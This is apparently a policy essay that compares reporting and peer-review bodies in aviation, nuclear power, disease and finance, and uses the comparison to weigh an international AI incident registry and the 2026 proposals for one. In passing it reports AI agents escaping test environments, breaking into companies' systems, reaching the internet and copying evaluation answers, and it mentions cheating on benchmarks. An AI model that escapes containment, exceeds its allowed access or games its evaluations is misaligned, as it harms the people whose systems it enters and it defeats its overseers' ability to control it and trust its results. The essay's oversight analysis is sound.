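In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake there and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS* traces the idea of a national reporting system to this accident.

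The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started its own reporting programme in May 1975. It promised not to punish most people who reported promptly, but pilots and others were wary of admitting mistakes to an agency that could discipline them. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA therefore asked NASA, which could not discipline them, to take over. Reynard directed the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

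The FAA does not use ASRS reports in enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation if the reporter meets four conditions, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the reporter in violation during the previous five years, and the reporter must have filed the report within ten days.

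Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably start without the waiver, but he considered the ban on using reports in enforcement essential. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, and people kept reporting. Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Airlines' own programmes now send reports to the ASRS electronically, so trust does not explain all of the later growth.

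At NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), two analysts screen each new report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event, sometimes telephone the reporter, remove the names and eventually destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, they alert an organisation that can correct it. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (NASA, 2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976, about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order a correction. According to its *ASRS Database Online*, it also does not verify the reports. It leaves investigation to the authorities.

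Many of the successes are small and easy to trace. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative replied that the area met the required standard, but that the airport would repaint a large X, making it bigger and moving it closer to the runway. NASA also credits the ASRS with helping to bring about larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

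The system's limits became clear on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress the board's analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through one airline programme, or about 18 a year, and the ASRS and other systems held more.

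Radar data showed a much worse problem than pilots' reports did. On average, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of arriving or departing airplanes 5.6 times a month. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, adds that 49 per cent of helicopters on the route where the collision happened had exceeded its altitude limits at least once. The Army's own reporting system contained no near misses there.

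The FAA had access to nearly all of this evidence. It also had every power it needed, because it both ran and regulated the air traffic service. One of its automated systems produced 874 preliminary reports of possible risks around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers, who looked mainly at whether people had followed the rules, classified none of them as a near midair collision. After a near miss in 2013, a working group of local controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. It also refused to mark "hotspots" on pilots' charts, saying that the term applied to ground traffic. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the agency closed part of the route after the crash.

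The same investigation found that information could change conduct without any order. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

People plausibly reported to the ASRS because it was separate from the regulator and protected those who reported. The FAA's first programme had also offered a waiver, so a waiver alone was evidently not enough. But that programme lasted less than a year, Reynard gives no figures for it, and he had an interest in NASA's success. What the reports achieved depended on who received them. The airport in Los Angeles could fix its problem with paint, whereas moving a helicopter route near Washington would have meant a dispute with powerful users of the airspace.

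An AI registry would need different rules from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who wrote it, but taking OpenAI's name out of an account of 1,200 agents on a message board would do little to hide the company. NASA destroys original reports to protect the people who file them, while investigators of an AI incident need the original logs. The ASRS also passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department, and breaking into another company's computers may well be a crime, so the same rules might leave reports of the most important containment failures unprotected. A better rule for AI would limit what recipients may do with a report, even when everyone knows which company filed it.

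### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. Each participating country names authorised users, who submit reports and pass other countries' lessons to their own plants. The IAEA regularly brings these users together to discuss recent events. Neither agency can use the system to shut down a reactor or fine its operator.

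The system receives few reports, but they are detailed. The IAEA's *Report on Safety Lessons Learned from Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences Worldwide* covers 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, when 35 countries took part. That averages just over two reports per country per year, though GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* notes that the number of reports a country submits is often out of proportion to the number of plants it runs. Each report describes an event, analyses its causes and lists what the plant did about it. More than 60 per cent of the reports involved human performance, and just over 30 per cent involved management or oversight. In Germany, a technical organisation checks whether each lesson applies to German plants and drafts recommendations if it does.

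In December 1999, a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. James Acton and Mark Hibbs write in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) that some European countries then strengthened their plants against extreme events. Japanese operators also knew about the flood, but the owner of Fukushima Daiichi did not upgrade the plant enough to withstand the tsunami of March 2011, and three of its reactors melted down. News of Blayais probably travelled by several channels, so the reporting system was only partly responsible for the European upgrades. More information about the flood would not have helped much in Japan, since the operators already knew about it.

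IAEA review missions have continued to find that insufficient use of operating experience is a root cause of significant events at nuclear plants.

Nuclear operators also inspect one another. American companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators worldwide founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, after Chernobyl. WANO sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to review each member, usually every few years. It keeps the results confidential and cannot compel a plant to follow its advice.

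In the United States, money reinforces this peer pressure. INPO rates each plant and shares the ratings with the chief executives of the other companies. A mutual insurer that the utilities own considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to help pay for a serious accident at any other reactor, with a maximum of more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one company's accident could ruin the rest.

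Peer pressure may need a regulator behind it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. American plants became more reliable in the years after 1979, but the commission tightened its rules over the same period, so nobody can credit the improvement to INPO alone.

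AI has few leading developers, which should make peer review practical. But they compete for the same customers, whereas American utilities traditionally served separate areas and had little to lose by helping one another. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and saw the same problem, because oil companies compete and guard their technology. AI developers also have no legal duty to pay for one another's accidents. An insurer could create a similar incentive, but it would need a rating that predicts losses, and nobody has yet shown that any AI safety rating does.

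Nuclear plants also change slowly, so a report on a faulty pump can help other plants for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, but test environments, contractors and monitoring methods last longer, so registry reports on those would have more lasting value.

### Disease

The International Health Regulations, which 196 states have accepted, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of certain outbreaks within 24 hours of assessing them. A government must report an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it could well spread across borders, and it could well lead to travel or trade restrictions. The duty is legally binding, but the WHO cannot punish a government that ignores it or enter a country without permission.

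Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets the WHO use unofficial sources, such as news stories, doctors and online mailing lists, without waiting for a government to report. Before acting on this information, the WHO must put it to the government concerned and try to verify it. Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever public health information it has. If the government turns down an offer of help and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

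Unofficial reports make up a large share of the signals the WHO receives. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO said it received about 7,000 signals of possible outbreaks in a typical month, of which its staff followed up about 300 and investigated about 30 in the field.

Unofficial reports mattered in the SARS outbreak of 2003 because China had no duty to report the disease. The regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. In April, WHO experts who had visited Beijing hospitals said publicly that the city had far more than the 37 cases it had admitted. A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, had already told journalists the same. On 20 April the government raised the figure to more than 300 and removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. The WHO also advised travellers to avoid several affected places, which gave governments an economic reason to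 cooperate.

By July, health authorities had contained the disease after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. Publicity from the WHO plausibly helped to change China's conduct, as did Jiang's disclosure and the press. The publicity explains less of the containment, because people with SARS were most infectious after they became ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them in time. In 2005, the WHO's members adopted the current regulations, which give the WHO the right to use unofficial reports.

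Emily Chan and colleagues (2010) found that, among outbreaks the WHO had verified, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The new regulations took effect only in 2007, and the internet spread throughout the period, so the regulations may not have caused the improvement.

With COVID-19, unofficial reports at first helped the WHO get information from China. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff saw a notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia, which an outbreak mailing list also reported. The WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January, asked again the next day and received details of 44 cases on 3 January. It informed other governments on 5 January.

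After that, the WHO depended heavily on what China chose to share. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before it became public, and that WHO officials complained in private about missing data while praising China in public. The officials apparently feared losing what access they had if they criticized China openly.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the WHO's work at the request of member states, reported in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020. The WHO's expert committee first met that day but was divided, and the WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 January. By then China had thousands of cases, but other countries had fewer than 100 in total. The panel called February a "lost month" because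 many governments still chose to wait and see after the declaration.

A separate committee that reviewed the regulations in 2021 put more of the blame on governments that had not followed them. The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. Members agreed on amendments in 2024, and most took effect in September 2025. The amendments added a higher alert level, a "pandemic emergency", but still gave the WHO no right to enter a country without consent.

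Prompt reporting can also bring a penalty. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The WHO had advised against such bans but could not stop them. A registry would have the same problem if customers or governments penalized the first developer to report a fault that its rivals shared.

The right to ask for verification would suit AI better than anything else in these precedents. In 2026, volunteers and victims found traces of misbehaving agents in public records. A registry could send such evidence to the developer that seemed responsible, and to its government, and ask for an answer within a fixed time. It could ask developers directly without a treaty. However, often only the developer can confirm whose agents visited a website, whereas a laboratory with a sample can confirm a virus without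 the government's help. If the registry received no answer, its best response would be to say so publicly.

### Finance

The G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, during the global financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union, along with several international bodies. They agree on recommendations by consensus and carry them out at home under their own laws. The board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and its small secretariat in Basel cannot inspect or fine a bank.

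Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) promise to undergo peer reviews. In a country review, officials from other members examine how one country has followed earlier advice. In a thematic review, they compare how all members have handled one subject. The FSB publishes the results, so a finance ministry that has fallen behind has to explain the delay to its peers and its own parliament.

National authorities send confidential data on the largest banks' exposures to a hub at the Bank for International Settlements, which supervisors use to see which banks depend on the same counterparties. This is close to the assessment of combined risk that AI lacks. The FSB does not collect incident reports from the public, but in 2025 it published a common format for firms to report cyberattacks and other operational failures to their national authorities.

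In 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommended that the world's most important banks hold enough capital and special debt to absorb their own losses if they failed, so that taxpayers would not have to rescue them. The minimum was 16 per cent of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18 per cent from 2022, with later dates for banks from emerging economies. FSB members made these minimums binding, and the banks raised the money. In 2021 the FSB concluded that the wider reforms had made large banks more resilient, though it was judging its own work.

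Credit Suisse, one of these banks, collapsed in March 2023. Switzerland was a member of the FSB, and its authorities had prepared a plan for closing the bank along the lines the FSB recommended. They instead arranged a takeover by UBS, another Swiss bank, with emergency legislation and public support. The FSB's review that October found that the recommended approach had been a workable alternative. The extra capital and debt had made both options easier, but nobody outside Switzerland could make its government follow the plan.

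Banks also adapted to how supervisors measured them. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that large banks reduced some activities at the end of the year, when supervisors collected the data that determined the banks' capital requirements, and expanded them afterwards. AI developers could do something similar if a registry announced which tests it would count and when.

The FSB most plausibly got results because its members already had the power to regulate banks. Their agreement also removed the excuse that strict rules would drive banks to countries with laxer ones. Fear after the 2008 crisis helped too, and no institution can create that at will. Peer review accompanied the reforms, but its effect is hard to separate from these other causes.

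Finance resembles frontier AI in some ways. About 30 banks matter most, they compete fiercely, and their products change quickly. This may be why Canada has proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). But most governments have no AI regulator with powers like those of a bank supervisor, so in many member countries nobody could enforce an AI board's recommendations. The FSB was also slow. Its rule on loss-absorbing debt first applied ten years after the FSB was created.

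### What an AI registry would need

The four fields differ from AI in ways that affect which of their methods would work.

| Field | Who reports or undergoes review | Rivalry | Pace of change | Agreement on causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Many thousands of pilots, controllers and others | Airlines compete but have long shared safety lessons | Slow | Good |
| Nuclear power | Plants in about 35 countries | Usually weak | Very slow | Good for equipment, weaker for human error |
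| Disease | 196 states | Fear of lost trade and tourism | Very fast during an outbreak | Good once a laboratory has a sample |
| Finance | About 30 of the largest banks; 24 countries and the EU | Strong | Fast | Partial |
| Frontier AI | A few developers, mostly American and Chinese | Strong | Very fast | Poor |

The lack of an agreed cause may be the hardest difference to deal with. The Los Angeles alert worked because everyone could see what a bigger X would do. If several developers' agents break out of their tests, experts may disagree about whether training, instructions or the test itself is the cause. A registry could still recommend precautions that make sense whichever explanation is right, such as cutting off internet access or replacing stolen passwords.

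Six conditions seem to make a body without powers useful, but they still need to be tested. They come from four well-known cases, and bodies that achieved nothing rarely become well known, so the sample is biased towards successes. The American railway scheme that copied the ASRS attracted few companies even though it met some of these conditions.

1. Some evidence comes from outside the organisations under scrutiny. Radar near Washington recorded far more close encounters than pilots reported, and a public notice alerted the WHO before China answered its questions. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

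2. People can report without handing evidence to whoever might punish them. This condition has good support from aviation, but it protects reporters only from official penalties. South Africa's experience with Omicron suggests that a registry would also need its members to agree in advance not to punish a country or company merely for reporting first.

3. The people who analyse the reports do not run the activity in question. FAA staff reviewed data about traffic that the FAA itself controlled, and they treated close encounters as a matter of compliance. The NTSB, which had no traffic to keep moving, identified the danger from much the same data, although it had the advantage of looking after the crash.

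4. The findings reach someone who can act and has a reason to. The helicopter operator that changed its procedures met this condition, as did the FSB's members. Fukushima's owner had the knowledge and the ability but apparently not enough reason. For AI, the right recipient will often be a deployer, a cloud company or a potential victim, since these can protect themselves even if the developer does nothing.

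5. Recipients have to answer. US law gives the Department of Transportation 90 days to respond to a recommendation from the NTSB. After a fatal collision between sightseeing planes in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require better traffic displays for air tours in busy areas. The FAA declined in November 2024. Two months later came the collision near Washington, after which an FAA official told the NTSB that the agency supported a much wider requirement. The answer did not prevent the accident, and the earlier proposal would not have covered the airliner, but the refusal was on record for anyone who wanted to challenge it. By contrast, members of the controllers' working group recalled getting little explanation of why the FAA had not adopted their proposals.

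6. Reporters hear what happened to their reports. NASA sends each one an acknowledgement, and Reynard warned that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. Pierobon (2026), in *Trusting the Process*, similarly argues that voluntary systems work only if people believe a report will lead to a meaningful response.

A registry could arrange most of these conditions itself. It has little control over the fourth, because it cannot give a recipient a reason to act. Insurers, customers and regulators can, so staff would need to write findings these groups can use. An insurer needs to know how often a fault leads to losses, while a hospital choosing a model needs to know whether the developer has fixed the fault.

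### Whether such bodies excuse inaction

Critics can argue that a body without enforcement powers is worse than none, because governments and companies can join it and claim to have dealt with the problem. A legislature that might have passed a reporting law could decide that the registry makes the law unnecessary, and a developer could advertise its membership without changing its practices.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the chemical industry. American manufacturers started a programme called Responsible Care after a toxic gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but for years nobody outside the industry checked whether they had. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme.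 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than statistically similar plants. Membership appears to have protected some companies from pressure to improve.

The collision near Washington is also evidence for the objection. The FAA had a documented safety system, several databases and regular reviews, and officials could easily mistake this activity for control of the risk. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* states that the agency did not analyse the data sufficiently or take timely corrective action. But the FAA had enforcement powers, so its failure is an argument against any body, with or without such powers, collecting reports and not using them.

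There is also experimental evidence that information alone can change conduct. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protected much of the traffic on the web. Some weeks later, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for systems that were still vulnerable. They had no authority over the operators, but emailed a randomly chosen half of them and used the rest as a control group, which they notified later. In the days after the first emails, about 40 per cent of the notified operators began repairs, compared with about 27 per cent of the control group.

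This experiment is more relevant to a registry's warnings than Responsible Care is, because the researchers came from outside the industry and told specific people about a specific fault. It also shows the limits of warnings, since most of the notified operators had still not acted. Heartbleed had a ready repair that cost its users little, so a warning that a developer should delay a profitable model would probably have a smaller effect.

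It is unclear whether a registry would delay legislation. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry's own body and stricter regulation grew together, which suggests that one need not displace the other. But the accident had frightened both the companies and the government, and an AI registry founded in a calmer period might well become a substitute for legislation. Its members could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start on a date for an outside review, with a published list of unanswered warnings and what each recipient had the power to do about them.

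## The international bodies proposed in 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments and scientists proposed five international arrangements that would do some of a registry's work. Two, Singapore's reporting pilot and the Paris call for AI safety and security, resemble a registry without enforcement powers. The other three go further. A group of scientists wants a duty to report containment failures, more than 20 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, and Canada suggested a board that would test models before release. None of the published proposals includes a charter, budget or staff list.

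### Singapore's reporting pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed on 28 October that interested countries try out a voluntary system for exchanging reports of AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting that the leaders of Norway and Finland hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and consider a wider framework only after learning what worked.

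Wong's main argument was that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments, businesses and other organisations use the models every day. These users encounter serious failures and near misses that may fall outside any existing reporting duty. He is right about EU law, since Article 55 puts no duty on deployers. If a bank in Singapore and a hospital in Norway both reported the same fault in the same model, the pilot might be the only place where anyone could notice the match.

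Users' reports would help less with containment failures, because the victims often do not know what happened. InfoCom notes that two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it from Anthropic. Users also rarely know which version of a model they were using or why it failed, so somebody would have to take their reports to the developer. Wong spoke of "interested parties" as well as countries, which could include developers, but neither CNA nor The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* mentions any role for them.

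Wong offered international aviation as the model because airlines and authorities study near misses as well as accidents and share the lessons. Singapore's pilot scheme would copy only aviation's voluntary reporting, though aviation also has legal obligations. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft on their territory, and the standards made under it call for mandatory reporting systems alongside voluntary ones.

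Wong did not say who would check and analyse the reports or what the public would see. He suggested drawing on the UN's scientific panel and on the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists drew up at a forum Singapore convenes. Both could help participants choose which incidents to collect, but neither has staff who read incident reports as they arrive. Without such staff, the pilot would do little more than circulate reports securely among its participants.

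### The Paris call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives, researchers and officials on 9 November, in person and by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

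The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can read. The repository could hold risk assessments, stress test results, benchmarking tools and instructions for red-teaming. It would collect capability findings, which the OECD's incident form is not suited to. A standard format would help make results comparable and could also expose omissions. If every entry had a space for the safeguards in use and the number of attempts, readers would notice when a developer left them blank.

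The declaration does not say who would run the repository or decide which findings are sensitive. If each developer decides for itself, it can publish its reassuring results and call the rest sensitive. This is the selective disclosure that Dye's model predicts. An independent curator with confidential access to the full results could prevent this, but the declaration does not provide for one.

Incident reports would be shared separately. The signatories committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements so that companies and governments classify incidents the same way and promptly share information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. They would also share "other material precursor signals of serious harm", a phrase broad enough to cover the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in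 May and June. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both signed, so either could now reasonably ask the other why it had received no warning, but neither could demand one. On a new body, the signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet agreed that they need a registry.

The commitment to whistleblowers is more definite. Governments promised secure and confidential channels through which "employees and other relevant stakeholders" can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. That wording could include contractors, whom California's law leaves out. Each government would still have to protect them in its own law, and the United States, where most leading developers are based, has not signed.

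The developers promise to support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. They also promise to keep the means to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Any power to compel the developers therefore stays with those authorities. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable or penalties.

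The Dutch version includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Neither gives anyone a right to verify what a developer has disclosed.

### The scientists' registry of containment failures

On 13 October several hundred scientists published an open letter about AI models that had broken out of their test environments. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom had counted 499 by 19 October. They include the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that he and the other drafters had consulted people in AI and computer security.

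The letter first asks organisations to "air-gap" (disconnect from outside networks) models that can carry out cyberattacks until standards exist for connecting them more safely. An international body would develop those standards in consultation with governments and experts, and would also record and track containment failures. Organisations would have to report such failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public.

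The recommendations that dpa-AFX quotes do not let this body inspect a laboratory or fine anyone, although BetaKit describes it as a regulator. Under the recommendations, organisations "must" report, but they do not specify who would compel them, so in practice national laws would have to create the duty. The body could then be a registry without enforcement powers that also writes technical standards, but without such laws it would depend on voluntary reports, as any registry would.

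The narrow scope should make the records more consistent. OpenAI would probably have had to report by late May, when some of its agents reached the internet and a team at the company noticed. However, the letter does not ask developers to submit capability findings. Staff would learn that a model had got out of its test environment but, without evaluators' results, might not know what it could do once outside.

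The letter calls for publicity "for both learning and accountability purposes", but Wei and Heim found that a single reporting system rarely achieves both. The letter's use of the word "eventually" may allow for both, since staff could study a report in confidence first and publish it after the repairs. The signatories would still need to settle how long publication could be delayed.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a major prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI, according to a Reuters story on CNA. A registry could still be useful if he is right, because the reporting systems in aviation and nuclear power handle engineering failures best, and a misconfigured test at one contractor had already affected several developers. The body's standards should concentrate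 on isolating test environments if LeCun is right, but should also deal with how developers train their models if Bengio is right, and the reports would help to settle which of them is.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act gives European officials reports and legal powers that an international registry would lack, but it does not require them to pass the lessons to other developers, and it reaches companies only through the European market. InfoCom mentions that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment and copied the answers to an evaluation from GitHub. A registry that received reports only from Western developers would probably have missed this case.

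OpenAI has adopted part of the first recommendation without waiting for any new body. According to CNA, the company announced in October that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and blocking their internet access.

### The leaders' call for an institution

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, during the annual gathering of leaders at the UN. It lists 22 names: leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. By 28 October, leaders of 11 more countries, including France and Switzerland, had endorsed it.

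The call makes separate requests of companies, governments and the UN's members. It asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators. That request seems better directed at governments, because a company can promise to test its own models but only a government can make testing mandatory for its competitors as well.

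Under the call, governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and improve transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". This shared reporting is the part of the call that most resembles a registry. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The call does not connect the shared reports to the new institution, so governments could create one without the other.

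Verification would take the institution well beyond a registry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a reporting system for nuclear plants that relies on what countries choose to send. It also has safeguards inspectors, who check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors can enter sites because governments have signed binding agreements to admit them. An AI institution would need similar agreements before it could check a developer's logs or test an unreleased model against the owner's wishes.

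The power to convene states, though it sounds milder, depends on somebody discovering that a model has crossed a threshold. The governments have not chosen any thresholds, and choosing them will be hard because results depend so much on how evaluators score a test. If the threshold were a time horizon of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen well short under METR's usual rule for cheating and easily exceeded it under either alternative. The institution would need a registry's records of test conditions to know whether to call a meeting.

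UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch and urged member states to explore the institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). His support may help put the idea on the UN's agenda, but only the member states can create and fund the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call binds nobody, sets up no agency and specifies no thresholds.

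### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's idea is the least settled. In mid-September Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested modelling an international AI safety body on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed a "technology stability board" with other members of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do.

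BetaKit later described Solomon's board as regulating the testing, evaluation and release of models, and said it would include ways to report incidents. The FSB, by contrast, does not test banks' products before they go on sale. Canada has not said whether the board could stop a release, which would make it a licensing authority, or would only publish its test results, which would make it an evaluator that also runs a registry. Companies and governments would react very differently to those two bodies.

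Testing before release would also miss some of the most serious cases. Most of the agents in the runs behind the Hugging Face breach used an internal research model. A board that tested only products awaiting release might never have seen that model. Incident reports would have to cover such models.

Membership is also undecided. The G7 includes the United States but not China. On 18 September Solomon also convened ministers from the G20, which includes both countries, to discuss safety. Two days later Carney named Canada, the United States, China and France as leaders in AI that must "join forces" on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. The politics were unfavourable, since Canada had walked out of trade talks with the United States the month before. On 3 December the board was still unconfirmed.

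### Who stayed out

The United States and China signed neither the September call nor the Paris declaration. Britain and France were missing from the September launch, but France endorsed the call within weeks and both signed in Paris. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not sign the Paris declaration. At least seven of the nine governments on the Dutch government's list for the Paris declaration had already backed the September call, but the list does not include some of the call's other supporters, including Germany, Singapore and the European Commission.

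American companies can take part without their government, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris. But a government can stop its companies from cooperating. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. A similar block could deprive a registry of its best source of capability findings.

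American officials have given several reasons for opposing international control. Vice President JD Vance complained at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, and argued for national independence instead of bureaucratic management. In 2026 Trump dismissed the growing calls for regulation as the product of a conspiracy, and he repeated his opposition in a speech at the UN on 22 September. *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*, a news-agency report carried by NDTV, describes the administration as opposing any binding rules that could hinder innovation while the country competes with China.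 The administration prefers voluntary commitments such as the White House accord.

Most of these objections concern binding rules. They give the administration strong reasons to oppose an institution with inspectors, but weaker reasons to stay out of a registry that has no enforcement powers. The objection about rivalry with China is harder to answer, because American officials could reasonably fear that Chinese laboratories would get reports on unreleased models through a registry that included China. Tiered access would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

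The administration does cooperate on AI when it chooses the partners and the subject. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended Macron's meeting. The United States has also agreed with China to open a channel for incidents, and on 16 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries. The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to protect sensitive technologies, supply chains and the infrastructure that AI depends on. It aims to keep the technology out of the wrong hands and does not deal with failures at the companies that make it.

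China's reasons for not joining the September call are less clear than the American ones. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions within the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai. It also objects to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development of AI. The call's request to UN members appears compatible with these positions. China may prefer an institution that it founded, or distrust a text that Western governments had largely written before inviting others to sign. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that China was meanwhile holding its own talks on AI safety with the United States.

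### Whether agreements without teeth are worth having

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris call, but to its lack of enforcement powers and of regulators to follow it up. He predicted that such an approach would fail because "it hasn't worked before". He suggested asking families in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, how effective the industry's voluntary standards are. A ChatGPT user carried out a school shooting there after OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about the user.

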